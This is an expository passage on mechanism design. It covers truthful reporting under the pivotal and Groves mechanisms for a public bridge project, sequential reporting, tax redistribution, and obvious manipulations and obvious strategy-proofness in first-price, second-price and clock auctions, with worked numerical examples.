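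People who play the mechanism for money often don't see that a false report can only harm them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?* (Kawagoe and Mori, 2001), subjects used the pivotal mechanism to decide on a public project of fixed size, and many did not report truthfully. Kawagoe and Mori's explanation is that in any particular situation, some other report does just as well as the truth. When the others report 13, for example, Carla gets 8 whether she reports 25, 17 or 300, so she can't tell from the result that reporting 300 was a risk. To see that the truth is the only safe report, she has to compare payoffs across many situations, and Kawagoe and Mori argue that subjects had trouble doing this without a thorough understanding of the payoffs.

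### An agent who sees the reports but not the values behind them

Now suppose the agent knows what the others have reported, how the rule treats each report she could make, and that the rule is efficient. But she does not know the others' value functions, so she cannot tell what values their reports represent. Apt and Estévez-Fernández ask whether such an agent can still have a reason to tell the truth.

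Three numbers are enough to answer this. Let $m$ be the amount by which agent $i$ prefers $d_{\text{true}}$ to $d_{\text{false}}$ at her true type, and $m'$ the amount by which she would prefer it if the false report were her true type:

$$m = v_i(d_{\text{true}}, \theta_i) - v_i(d_{\text{false}}, \theta_i), \qquad m' = v_i(d_{\text{true}}, \theta'_i) - v_i(d_{\text{false}}, \theta'_i).$$

Let $w$ be the amount by which the others, taken together, prefer $d_{\text{false}}$ to $d_{\text{true}}$. The agent can calculate $m$ and $m'$ but not $w$. Because the rule is efficient, it takes $d_{\text{true}}$ at her true type only if $m \ge w$, and $d_{\text{false}}$ at the false type only if $w \ge m'$. By the lemma, the false report costs her $m - w$. Therefore

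$$0 \;\le\; \text{cost of the false report} = m - w \;\le\; m - m'.$$

Suppose again that Carla has type 25 and considers reporting 15. She knows only that the town builds the bridge at one report and not at the other. After paying her share, she values the bridge at 15, so $m = 15$. An agent of type 15 would value it at 5, so $m' = 5$. She can conclude that the others' net preference against the bridge lies between 5 and 15 and that the lie costs her between 0 and 10. If she also knew that the others' reports meant 6 and 7 in money, she could work out that $w = 7$ and that the lie costs her 8.

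Apt and Estévez-Fernández prove two theorems about the condition $m > m'$. Written out in full, it is

$$v_i(d_{\text{true}}, \theta_i) + v_i(d_{\text{false}}, \theta'_i) \;>\; v_i(d_{\text{false}}, \theta_i) + v_i(d_{\text{true}}, \theta'_i).$$

Their Theorem 3.3 is that the inequality must hold whenever a false report makes the agent worse off. In the proof, $m > w$ because the false report makes the agent worse off. Efficiency gives $w \ge m'$, so $m > m'$.

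Theorem 3.2 goes in the other direction. Suppose that agent $i$ has only the two types $\theta_i$ and $\theta'_i$, that each other agent has a single type, and that the inequality holds. Then the others could have value functions under which the rule is efficient and the false report makes $i$ worse off. To prove it, we build such value functions:

1. Choose a number $w$ with $m' \le w < m$. The number $m'$ itself will do.
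2. Pick one other agent $j$, and let $j$ value $d_{\text{true}}$ at 0 and $d_{\text{false}}$ at $w$. Let everyone else apart from $i$ value every decision at 0.
3. At the true type, $d_{\text{true}}$ then beats $d_{\text{false}}$ by $m - w$, which is positive. At the false type, $d_{\text{false}}$ does at least as well as $d_{\text{true}}$, because $w - m'$ is zero or more.
4. For each remaining decision, give $j$ a value so low that its total stays below that of $d_{\text{true}}$ at the true type and below that of $d_{\text{false}}$ at the false type.

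The rule is now efficient at both types, and the false report leaves $i$ worse off by exactly $m - w$, a positive amount. The printed proof omits the fourth step and has an inequality reversed, but the theorem is correct.

An agent in this position can't gain from a false report, whatever the others' value functions are. If $m = m'$, she also knows it won't hurt her, because $w$ has to equal both. If $m > m'$, a loss is possible but not certain, since the others' actual $w$ may equal $m$, in which case the false report doesn't hurt her.

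### Which rules taxes can support

The remaining possibility, $m < m'$, can't occur with an efficient rule or with any other rule that taxes make strategy-proof. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, call a rule weakly monotone if $m \ge m'$ whenever a change in one agent's type changes the decision. This condition is the weak form of the inequality in Apt and Estévez-Fernández's theorems.

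The proof that $m \ge m'$ is necessary is similar to the argument with $w$. Let the agent's tax be $t$ after reporting $\theta_i$ and $t'$ after reporting $\theta'_i$. An agent of type $\theta_i$ has no reason to claim $\theta'_i$ only if $m \ge t' - t$, and an agent of type $\theta'_i$ has no reason to claim $\theta_i$ only if $t' - t \ge m'$. Together, these give $m \ge m'$. In a Groves mechanism, $t' - t$ is $w$, the others' preference for $d_{\text{false}}$.

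Weak monotonicity does not guarantee that suitable taxes exist. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with a single agent, three types and three decisions.

| Type | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ | Value of $z$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | $x$ |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | $y$ |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | $z$ |

Each pair of types passes the test, but no taxes can stop all three from reporting falsely. Types 1 and 2 pass, for instance, because type 2 prefers $y$ to $x$ by 60 and type 1 by only 55. To stop type 1 from claiming to be type 2, the tax for $y$ must be at least 55 higher than the tax for $x$. To stop type 2 from claiming to be type 3, the tax for $z$ must be at least 25 higher than the tax for $y$. So $z$ costs at least 80 more than $x$. Type 3 values $z$ at only 75 more than $x$, so it will claim to be type 1.

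The example depends on there being so few types. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak monotonicity is sufficient if the agent's type can be any list of non-negative values that respects any commonly known ranking of the decisions. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) gives two related results. Weak monotonicity is sufficient for a rule with finitely many decisions if the possible value functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also possible. In all other cases, a stronger condition due to Rochet, cycle monotonicity, is both necessary and sufficient. It compares whole loops of types, such as 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

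For the bridge, weak monotonicity means only that raising a report never stops the project. Many inefficient rules satisfy this condition, including majority voting and the rule that builds if at least one type exceeds the share. An efficient rule satisfies it too, but then the town has almost no choice of taxes.

### Why no other taxes will do

Suppose that Anna and Bram report 6 and 7, so that an efficient town builds if Carla reports 17 or more. Every report from 17 upwards leads to the same decision, so they must all carry the same tax. Otherwise, Carla would report whichever number had the lowest tax. For the same reason, all reports below 17 must share one tax. The town can therefore influence Carla's choice only through how much more she pays when it builds than when it doesn't.

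That number has to be 7. If Carla's type is 17, the bridge is worth 7 to her after her share, and she must not gain by understating her type to stop it, so the extra charge can't exceed 7. If her type is just below 17, the bridge is worth just under 7 to her, and she must not gain by overstating her type to get it built, so the charge can't be noticeably less than 7. The pivotal mechanism charges her exactly this amount. The town may also add or subtract the same sum whether or not the bridge is built, but that sum can depend only on what Anna and Bram report. This sum is the term $h_i$ in the Groves formula.

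Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved the general result, which economists call the Green–Laffont theorem. If an agent's type can be any assignment of values to the decisions, and the rule is efficient, then the only taxes that make it strategy-proof are Groves taxes. *Mechanism Design* includes a full proof, which runs as follows:

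1. Any tax at all can be written as the others' total value plus a remainder $h_i(\theta)$, which might depend on $i$'s own report. We have to show that it doesn't.
2. Two reports that lead to the same decision must have the same remainder. Otherwise an agent whose true type was the one with the smaller remainder would report the other.
3. Suppose that two reports $\theta_i$ and $\theta'_i$ have different remainders, and that the one for $\theta_i$ is larger by $g$. By step 2 they lead to different decisions, $d$ and $d'$.
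4. Since any values are possible, some type of agent $i$ makes the total value of $d'$ equal to a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $g$, and the total value of every other decision equal to 0.
5. If an agent of that type tells the truth, the town takes $d'$, and the payoff is $\varepsilon$ plus the smaller remainder. If the agent reports $\theta_i$, the town takes $d$, and the payoff is 0 plus the larger remainder. The lie gains $g - \varepsilon$, so the taxes don't make the rule strategy-proof.

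The bridge does not meet the theorem's condition, because not building is worth 0 to every type. But Holmström proved that only Groves taxes work whenever any possible value function can be changed smoothly into any other without leaving the set of possible ones. This holds for every convex set of value functions, including the bridge's when types can be any non-negative number. He regarded the result as bad news, because Groves taxes need not add up to zero and his theorem rules out most hopes of finding better taxes by narrowing the set of types.

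The smoothness condition matters because, as Holmström notes, counterexamples are easy to find when types come in separate steps. Whole-number types on the bridge provide one. With the others at 13, the bridge is worth 7 to a Carla of type 17 and 6 to a Carla of type 16. No type lies in between, so the town can charge her any amount from 6 to 7 for changing the decision and still leave her no reason to lie.

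### Taxes that nobody receives

The consequences are plainest when the types are 4, 3 and 22 and the town doesn't build.

| Agent and type | Sum of the others' reports | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 4 | 25 | −5 | −5 |
| Bram, 3 | 26 | −6 | −6 |
| Carla, 22 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Without Anna, the other two would have reported a total of 25 towards their combined share of 20, so the bridge would have been worth 5 to them. Her report prevents it, so she pays a tax of 5. Bram pays 6 for the same reason. Not building the bridge is the efficient decision and has a total value of 0, but the taxes leave the group 11 worse off. Anna and Bram would both have been better off if the town had not asked for reports.

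The town can't give the 11 to Carla without giving her a reason to lie. If she knew she would receive whatever the others paid, she could report 22.9. The reports would add up to 29.9, so the town still wouldn't build, but Anna's tax would rise to 5.9 and Bram's to 6.9, and Carla would receive 12.8. The same problem arises with any refund that an agent can influence through her own report.

Strategy-proofness also doesn't protect the town against agents who plan together. If Anna and Bram both report 0, the town doesn't build and each pays only 2. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because each agent's tax depends on what the other reports.

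A refund is safe if it depends only on the other agents' reports. The Bailey–Cavallo mechanism, for example, gives each agent $1/n$ of the smallest total tax the town could have collected, given what the others reported. It returns a large part of the money in a single-item auction, but *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, by Guo, Markakis, Apt and Conitzer, shows that it returns nothing on the bridge. The smallest possible total there is always zero, because if the others report less than 20, no one is taxed when the agent reports 0, and if they report 20 or more, no one is taxed when she reports 30.

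They also prove a stronger result for equal cost shares. No Groves mechanism that never needs outside money gives the agents at least as much in total as the pivotal mechanism at every type profile and more at some. If the cost shares differ, such a mechanism exists.

With equal shares, then, a town can reduce the waste at some profiles only by increasing it at others. That may still be worthwhile, because the pivotal mechanism wastes so much in its worst case. Suppose that no type exceeds 30 and that the types are 0, 0 and just under 30. The town doesn't build, so the three agents keep the 30 that a bridge would have cost them, but Anna and Bram each pay almost 10 in tax. The group is left with about a third of what it could have had. With $n$ agents, the fraction can be as low as $1/n$.

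Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, reports that the best mechanism for three agents guarantees two thirds. He also shows that the guaranteed fraction can approach 1 as the number of agents grows, when types can be any real numbers up to the project's cost. This settles a question open since 2012. Earlier guarantees reached 1 only if all types were fractions with a limited denominator, and otherwise reached one half.

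To return all the money, the town would need to know how far the total of all reports falls short of the cost, but an agent's refund must not depend on that agent's own report. Guo's mechanism estimates the shortfall by replacing the agent's own report with each of the other reports in turn and averaging the results. It then estimates the error of that estimate in the same way, then the error of the second estimate, and so on. A small extra charge, also independent of the agent's own report, covers the largest error that can remain, so the town never runs a deficit. Guo's bound on the fraction lost shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\log \log n$, and going from a thousand agents to a billion raises $\log \log n$ only from about 1.9 to 3.0.

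## The same project with reports made in turn: false reports known to be harmless

Guo's mechanism reduces the waste by changing the tax formula. Apt and Estévez-Fernández keep the pivotal tax but have the agents report one after another, in a random order, with everyone hearing each report. After the last report, the agents can work out the decision and the taxes themselves, so they don't need a central planner.

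An agent who speaks late may be able to tell that a certain false report will lead to the same decision as the truth. With Groves taxes, that report does not affect her payoff, which changes only if the total value of the decision changes. It can still change what the other agents pay.

### When a false report is safe

When agents report in turn, a strategy for the agent in place $i$ is a function $s_i(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_i)$ that determines her report from the earlier reports and her own true type. Telling the truth is the strategy $s_i = \theta_i$, which ignores the earlier reports.

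Lemma 6.1 in Apt and Estévez-Fernández is a test for such strategies in any Groves mechanism:

- If a strategy leads to the same decision as the truth whatever the earlier and later agents report, no other report can do better for the agent.
- If, for some list of reports, it leads to a decision with a different total value, it does worse than the truth there.

For the bridge, their Theorem 7.1 gives a strategy that passes this test. The agent adds her own true type to the reports she has heard, and then:

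1. If the sum has reached $c$, she reports $c$.
2. If the sum is below $c$ and she is the last to speak, she reports 0.
3. If the sum is below $c$ and others have yet to speak, she tells the truth.

Reports can't be negative, so once the sum reaches $c$, later reports can't bring it below $c$. If an agent's true report would leave the sum at $c$ or more, the town builds whether she reports the truth or $c$. If she is last and her true report would leave the sum short of $c$, the town doesn't build if she reports the truth or 0. If the sum would be short and others have yet to report, she can't tell what the town will do, and every false report is a risk.

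To follow this strategy, an agent needs to know the cost, the sum of the earlier reports and whether anyone will report after her. She doesn't need to know whether the earlier reports were honest, or even how large her own share is.

### Why the other agents pay less

Under the pivotal mechanism, an agent pays only if the others' reports favour the opposite decision. Suppose that Bram reports the whole cost of the bridge. To work out Carla's tax, the town adds up everybody's reports except hers, and that sum includes the whole cost. The others' reports therefore favour building the bridge, so she pays nothing. Nobody else pays either, except possibly Bram.

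If the town doesn't build, an agent pays the amount by which the others' reports exceed their combined share. When the last speaker reports 0, this amount is as small as possible for everyone else. Theorem 7.2 in Apt and Estévez-Fernández covers both cases and shows that whenever the strategy calls for a false report, that report minimises every other agent's tax at once, among all reports that leave the decision unchanged. The speaker can't lower her own tax this way, because it depends on what the others report.

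The published examples have a cost of 300, so each share is 100. In one, Anna, Bram and Carla have types 60, 70 and 250, ten times the earlier 6, 7 and 25. With simultaneous reports, Carla pays a tax of 70 and her payoff is 80. Her payoff is 150 in the printed table, which leaves out the tax. In the other example, Carla's type is 150 instead of 250, so the types sum to 280, less than the cost, and the town doesn't build. Anna then pays a tax of 20 and Bram pays 10.

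The table gives the taxes for every order of reporting when all three agents follow the strategy. The last column has the same types as the middle one but adds upper limits on what each agent can report, which are discussed below.

| Order of speaking | Types 60, 70, 250 | Types 60, 70, 150 | Types 60, 70, 150, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, truthfully | Carla 70 | Anna 20, Bram 10 | Anna 20, Bram 10 |
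| Anna, Bram, Carla | Carla 70 | none | none |
| Bram, Anna, Carla | Carla 70 | none | none |
| Anna, Carla, Bram | none | Bram 10 | none |
| Carla, Anna, Bram | none | Bram 10 | none |
| Bram, Carla, Anna | none | Anna 20 | Anna 20 |
| Carla, Bram, Anna | none | Anna 20 | Anna 20 |

With types 60, 70 and 250, the tax disappears in four of the six orders. If Carla speaks first, for example, she truthfully reports 250. Anna speaks next and adds her 60, which brings the sum to 310. Because this is above 300, she reports 300, and Bram does the same. Carla then pays no tax, so her payoff rises from 80 to 150, and the others are no worse off.

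If Carla reports last, Anna and Bram have to report before they know that the town will build. Bram, who reports second, could still save Carla the 70 by reporting 300, but he would risk a loss. If Carla then truthfully reported 100, the town would spend 300 on a bridge worth 230, and Bram would bear the whole loss of 70.

With types 60, 70 and 150, no agent can be sure that a false report is harmless until the last turn. By reporting 0, the last speaker removes the other agents' taxes but not her own. All taxes therefore disappear only in the two orders where Carla, who owes no tax, speaks last.

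*Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, by the same two authors, proves that for any types, some order removes every tax. The main step is to show that the agents can't all pay a tax. Suppose that the town builds and everybody pays. Then for each agent, the others' reports sum to less than their shares, $(n-1)c/n$. Adding up these $n$ inequalities counts each report $n-1$ times, so the reports total less than $c$, and the town would not have built. The argument for a town that doesn't build is the same with the inequalities reversed. So there is always an order that ends with an agent who pays nothing, but the town can't choose it in advance because it depends on the types.

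The same paper gives a small improvement for ties. Suppose that the types are 110, 80 and 110, which add up to 300, and that Carla speaks last. If she reports 300, the payoffs are 10 for Anna, −20 for Bram and 0 for Carla. If she reports 0, the town doesn't build and nobody pays, so all three get 0. Carla gets 0 either way, but the group's total payoff is 10 higher if she reports 0. Anna would do better with a report of 300 and Bram with a report of 0, so no report of Carla's is best for both of them.

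### Known limits on types

Agents who know the most that later agents could report can sometimes tell earlier that the bridge will not be built. Section 8 of Apt and Estévez-Fernández gives each agent $j$ a maximum type $r_j$ that everybody knows. An agent reports 0 if the sum so far, including her own type, would stay below $c$ even if every later agent reported the maximum. If this sum has reached $c$, she reports her own maximum. Otherwise she reports her true type.

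The types are again 60, 70 and 150, with maximums of 100, 80 and 150. If Anna speaks first, she knows the sum will be at most 60 + 80 + 150 = 290, so she reports 0. If she speaks second, after Carla, the sum can reach at most 150 + 60 + 80 = 290, and she again reports 0. This removes the tax of 10 that Bram would otherwise have paid as last speaker. The limits don't help when Anna speaks last. Bram and Carla's types add up to 220 and Anna could report as much as 100, so neither of them can rule out the bridge, and Anna still pays 20.

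The same reasoning works when the town has to choose one of several projects and each agent reports a value for each project. If one project leads by more than the later speakers could overcome, an agent can safely report her maximum for it and 0 for all the others. In the published example, Anna values two projects at 6 and 9, Bram at 12 and 1, and Carla at 30 and 40. The second project wins by 50 to 48, and with simultaneous reports Anna pays a tax of 1 and Carla pays 8. Once Anna and Carla have both spoken, the second project leads by 49 to 36, which Bram can't overturn because his maximum for the first project is 12. If he speaks last, whoever speaks before him knows this, and no one pays a tax.

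### When the later agents react

So far each agent has treated the later reports as fixed. But the later agents hear her report, and under the strategy they respond to it.

Suppose that, for the bridge that costs 30, Carla, whose type is 22, reports first, followed by Anna with type 4 and Bram with type 3. If all three follow the strategy, Carla reports 22, Anna reports 4, and Bram reports 0 because he sees that reporting 3 would bring the sum to only 29. The town doesn't build the bridge, and Carla gets 0.

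If Carla reports 30 instead, the town will build regardless of what Anna and Bram report. Their payoffs are therefore −6 and −7, but Carla's payoff depends on their reports.

| Anna and Bram report | Carla's tax | Carla's payoff | Anna's payoff | Bram's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 (the truth) | 13 | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| 30 and 30 (the strategy) | 0 | 12 | −6 | −7 |
| 0 and 0 | 20 | −8 | −6 | −7 |

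Carla's lie loses her 1 if Anna and Bram are truthful, as the pivotal mechanism is designed to ensure, but gains her 12 if they follow the strategy, because their reports of 30 eliminate her tax. The bridge is still worth 1 less than it costs, and Anna and Bram bear the loss. To judge whether her false report benefits her, Carla has to know how Anna and Bram will choose among reports that are equally good for them, which their types alone don't determine.

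The group's loss can be much larger than 1. With types 0, 0 and 11, Carla again gains 1 while the group loses 19, as under the rule without taxes.

An opponent of the bridge can use the same trick. Suppose Anna speaks first and has type 6, followed by Bram with type 12 and Carla with type 13. The sum is 31, so if Anna is honest the town builds and she loses 4. If she reports 0, the sum is only 25, so Carla, speaking last, reports 0. The town doesn't build, Anna pays no tax, and she gets 0. If Carla had truthfully reported 13, Anna would have paid a tax of 5 and regretted the lie.

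In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as any other whatever the other agents do, which in a game played in turn includes reacting to earlier reports. Apt and Estévez-Fernández call the strategy in Theorem 7.1 dominant, but their definition compares an agent's possible reports with the later reports held fixed. In *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems* they call it optimal. An optimal strategy is a best response if the later agents' reports don't depend on the earlier ones, as when everybody tells the truth. Optimal and dominant in the game-theoretic sense are equivalent only for the last agent to report.

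Carla, speaking first, has no dominant strategy in the usual sense. The paper proves that if an agent's type leaves the sum below $c$ and others have yet to speak, her only optimal report is the truth. A dominant strategy must also be optimal, so it would have Carla report her true type, 22. But when Anna and Bram follow the strategy, reporting 22 earns her 0 and reporting 30 earns her 12.

Another defense of the strategy would be to show that it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The paper includes such a theorem, but it depends on a special definition of the agents' preferences. An agent first compares two strategies against fixed reports, and considers how the others would actually respond only if the two strategies tie. Carla's report of 30 loses the first comparison, so her gain of 12 doesn't count. The paper acknowledges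 that the theorem needs this definition. Without it, an early speaker whose type exceeds her share gains $\theta_i - c/n$ by reporting $c$ when the types sum to less than $c$, which for Carla is 22 − 10 = 12.

With ordinary preferences, then, the strategies that avoid the taxes are not an equilibrium. Everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, since truthful agents don't react to what they hear, but it leaves the taxes unchanged.

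### Which rules survive reporting in turn

The same thing happens in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Apt and Markakis (2008), in *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding*, prove that when bidders announce their bids in turn, only the last bidder has a dominant strategy in the full sense of the term. Suppose that two bidders value the object at 1 and 2, and that a bidder who can't win at a price worth paying bids 0. If the bidder with value 1 goes first and bids 3, the other bids 0. The first bidder then wins, pays 0 and gains 1, whereas an honest bid would have gained nothing.

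Schummer and Velez (2019), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, attribute this problem to bossiness. A rule is bossy if an agent can change her report in a way that changes somebody else's payoff but not her own. The pivotal mechanism is bossy, as Anna and Bram's three pairs of reports show. If a strategy-proof rule isn't bossy and agents who report in turn know each other's types, every equilibrium in which they respond sensibly at each turn gives the same payoffs as honest reporting.

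When agents are unsure of each other's types, even this can fail, because an agent may wrongly believe that her false report is harmless. In Schummer and Velez's example, a rule divides 4 units of a good among four agents, each with an ideal amount. If the ideals add up to more than 4, everybody gets an equal share, except that those who want less than that get their ideal. Agent 1 wants 3 units, agent 2 wants 1, and the others want none, so honest reports would give everybody exactly what they want. But the agents' types are correlated, and agent 2 would take a report of 3 as a sign that the other two want 2 units each. She would then expect 1 unit whether she reported 1 or 2, so she might report 2, and she and agent 1 would get 2 units each, which neither wants. Agent 1 foresees this, so she reports 2.5 and gets 2.5 units. For agents who report in a fixed order, Schummer and Velez prove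 that such cases can't arise if no group's private information ever rules out a possible type of somebody outside the group.

Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, show when truth-telling under a strategy-proof rule remains dominant in the full sense if agents reveal their types in stages. It does so if and only if, at every point where one agent learns something about another's report, the agent who learns it cannot respond in a way that makes the other regret telling the truth, holding everybody else's strategy fixed. The bridge example fails this condition because Anna and Bram can respond one way to an honest Carla and another way to a lying Carla.

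The running example, a rule for two voters and three candidates, passes. The candidates L, M and R stand from left to right. The rule elects L if both voters report L, R if both report R, and M otherwise. The second voter can't make the first voter's honesty a mistake, even if she hears the first report in full. A first voter who likes L best and R least gets L or M by reporting truthfully, and M or R with any other report.

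## Selling one object: the same best strategy, seen in one auction and missed in another

An auction of one object decides who gets it. An agent's type is what the object is worth to her, and she receives that value if she wins and nothing if she loses. Giving the object to the highest bidder is efficient if the bids are honest. If winning were free, anyone who wanted the object would bid an enormous amount, so the seller has to charge something. How he sets the price and collects the bids determines what a bidder must know to tell whether a false bid would benefit her.

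### Paying your own bid

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay value a painting at 4, 5 and 7, the values in an example from *Mechanism Design*. If everybody bids truthfully, Fay wins, pays her full value of 7, and gains nothing. If she bids 6 instead, she still wins and gains 1.

Fay can see from the rule alone that she can gain by bidding below her value. A truthful bid gives her 0 whether she wins or loses, while a bid of 6 gives her 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. The bid of 6 is therefore a dominating misreport, and so is every other bid between 0 and 7.

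To decide how low to bid, she needs to know how many rivals she has and how they are likely to bid. If she knows that the highest rival bid is 5, she should bid just above 5. If she knows only that she has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, then a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/10$ and gains $(7-b)\,b/10$ on average. The best bid is 3.50, with an average gain of about 1.23. With two such rivals, the best bid rises to 4.67. Meanwhile, her rivals are trying to work out how she is likely to bid.

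Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, define a class of false reports that agents can spot in this way. Write $u_i(\theta'_i, \theta_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s payoff, at the true type $\theta_i$, from reporting $\theta'_i$ when the others report $\theta_{-i}$. A profitable misreport $\theta'_i$ is an obvious manipulation if

$$\max_{\theta_{-i}} u_i(\theta'_i, \theta_{-i}) > \max_{\theta_{-i}} u_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \quad\text{or}\quad \min_{\theta_{-i}} u_i(\theta'_i, \theta_{-i}) > \min_{\theta_{-i}} u_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}).$$

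In words, the lie's best possible outcome is better than the truth's best, or its worst possible outcome is better than the truth's worst. The two best cases may come from different reports by the others. For Fay, the best case is 1 with a bid of 6 and 0 with a bid of 7.

The definition suits an agent who knows which outcomes each report can lead to but can't reason that "if the others do this, the truth gives me that and the lie gives me something else". Economists call this contingent reasoning. Troyan and Morrill prove that a profitable misreport is obvious if and only if an agent incapable of contingent reasoning can recognise it as profitable.

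Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, cite some evidence that real bidders notice the difference. Researchers have found that bidders understate their values when a seller offers many identical units and winners pay their own bids. In uniform-price auctions, where every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit, bidders can also gain by lying, but there is little evidence that they do. The evidence is hard to interpret because researchers usually don't know what the units are worth to the bidders.

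Archbold and colleagues also consider agents who compare only the best cases or only the worst cases. If Fay looks only at worst cases, she has no reason to lower her bid, because the worst outcome is 0 whether she bids 6 or 7. They then study a sale between one seller and one buyer who both have private information. Suppose that the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be anywhere from 0 to 10, that the object should change hands whenever the value is at least the cost, and that nobody who is honest may lose money. If agents compare only worst cases, a rule without obvious manipulations needs no outside money. If they compare only best cases, no finite subsidy is enough, even if the seller receives a thousand times what the buyer pays.

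A short argument shows why:

1. A buyer who claims a value of 0 can get the object from a seller whose cost is 0, and then pays nothing. An honest buyer of any type must therefore also get the object free from some seller, or lying would have the better best case.
2. If that seller's cost is above 0, he must receive money although the buyer pays none, and no multiple of nothing will cover it. So every type of buyer gets the object free from the seller whose cost is 0, and that seller receives nothing whoever the buyer is.
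3. But this seller could claim a cost of 10 and receive at least 10 from a buyer who values the object at 10. His lie has a better best case than the truth.

### Paying the second-highest bid

The pivotal mechanism charges each agent the loss that her report causes the others. If Fay hadn't taken part, Emil would have won the painting, which is worth 5 to him, so her tax is 5 and her gain is 2. Dora and Emil don't change the decision, so they pay nothing. In general, the winner pays the highest bid among the others, so the pivotal mechanism is a second-price auction.

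Every Groves mechanism is strategy-proof, but we can also show this directly for this one. Let $m$ be the highest bid among Fay's rivals. The table compares bidding her true value, 7, with overbidding at 9 and underbidding at 6, leaving ties aside.

| Highest rival bid $m$ | Fay bids 7 (truth) | Fay bids 9 | Fay bids 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 6 | $7 - m$ | $7 - m$ | $7 - m$ |
| between 6 and 7 | $7 - m$ | $7 - m$ | 0 |
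| between 7 and 9 | 0 | $7 - m$, a loss | 0 |
| above 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Fay wins, she pays $m$ whatever she bid, so her bid only determines whether she buys at that price. She wants to buy if $m$ is below 7 and not otherwise, and a bid of 7 achieves this for every $m$.

In the bridge example, the pivotal tax was wasted because nobody could safely receive it, but in a sale it is the seller's income. If there is no seller, as when three heirs want to give a clock to whoever values it most, the Bailey–Cavallo refunds return most of the money to the group. With values of 18, 21 and 24, *Mechanism Design* shows that the highest bidder pays a net 15 and the others receive 7 and 6, so only 2 leaves the group, compared with 21 without the refunds.

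The economist William Vickrey proposed the second-price auction in a 1961 article, although stamp dealers had used it as early as 1893 (Li 2024, *Designing Simple Mechanisms*). Vickrey thought it would spare bidders "mental strain", because each has only to decide what the object is worth to her. He compared it to an ascending auction. In the version economists call a clock auction, the price rises steadily, each bidder stays in or quits for good, and the last one left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit. Choosing when to quit is like choosing a sealed bid, because the bidder with the highest quitting price wins and pays the second-highest. A bidder should therefore quit when the price reaches her value.

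### Ten dollars against eleven

Under standard theory, a bidder who understands one of these auctions should understand the other. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why she might not, with the example of a bidder who values an object at 10 dollars.

In the sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values the object at 10 has to hold the rival bids fixed and compare case by case to see that bidding 11 is no better than bidding 10. Without that comparison, 11 could well seem better, because she might win at a price of 3 with it and gain 7, while with a bid of 10 she might lose and gain nothing. But whenever 11 wins at 3, 10 wins at 3 as well. The two bids lead to different results only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 11, and then bidding 11 makes her pay more than the object is worth to her.

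In the clock auction, she faces a simpler choice. If the price is 8, quitting gives her 0 for certain, while staying in and planning to quit at 10 gives her at least 0. Once the price is above 10, quitting gives her 0 and staying in gives her at most 0. She never has to work out how the outcomes of staying and quitting depend on what her rivals do.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if it passes the following test against every other strategy. At each point where the two strategies first lead the agent to act differently, the worst outcome the first can lead to must be at least as good as the best outcome the other can lead to, across everything the other agents may have done or may still do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if telling the truth is obviously dominant for every agent and every type. This is stricter than strategy-proofness, which compares outcomes only for the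 same behaviour by the others.

The next table gives the possible payoffs for the bidder who values the object at 10.

| Auction | Truth | Possible payoffs | Alternative | Possible payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | bid 10 | 0 | bid 8 | 0 or 2 |
| Second-price | bid 10 | 0 to 10 | bid 11 | −1 to 10 |
| Second-price | bid 10 | 0 to 10 | bid 8 | 0, or 2 to 10 |
| Clock, price now 8 | stay until 10 | 0 to 2 | quit now | 0 |
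| Clock, price now 12 | quit now | 0 | stay until 13 | 0, or −3 to −2 |

A bidder who knows only these payoffs can tell that she should lower her bid in the first-price auction and be truthful in the clock auction, but she can't tell what to do in the second-price auction. The second-price auction has no obvious manipulation, because neither a bid of 8 nor a bid of 11 has a better best case or worst case than the truthful bid of 10. It also isn't obviously strategy-proof, because the best case of each false bid is better than the worst case of the truthful one.

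For each mechanism, such a bidder knows only the points at which she may have to act, the actions open to her there, and the outcomes that could follow from each sequence of her own actions. Two mechanisms that match in all these respects look the same to her. Li's first theorem states that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if she can recognise it as dominant from this knowledge, meaning that it is dominant in every mechanism that looks the same to her.

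The second-price auction fails because it looks the same as a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bid of 12 either wins at a price of no more than 12 or loses and costs nothing. Suppose that our bidder values the object at 10 and her rivals bid 11 and 6. A bid of 12 gains her 4 in a third-price auction, where she pays 6, but leaves her 1 worse off in a second-price auction, where she pays 11. A bidder who can't tell the rules apart can't know that overbidding is a mistake in the second-price auction.

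According to Li's later survey, an auction that is efficient and charges only the winner is obviously strategy-proof if and only if it is an ascending auction. The revelation principle guarantees that truthful reporting can be made optimal in a mechanism that asks every agent to report a type in a single step but, as this result shows, not that agents will find it obvious.

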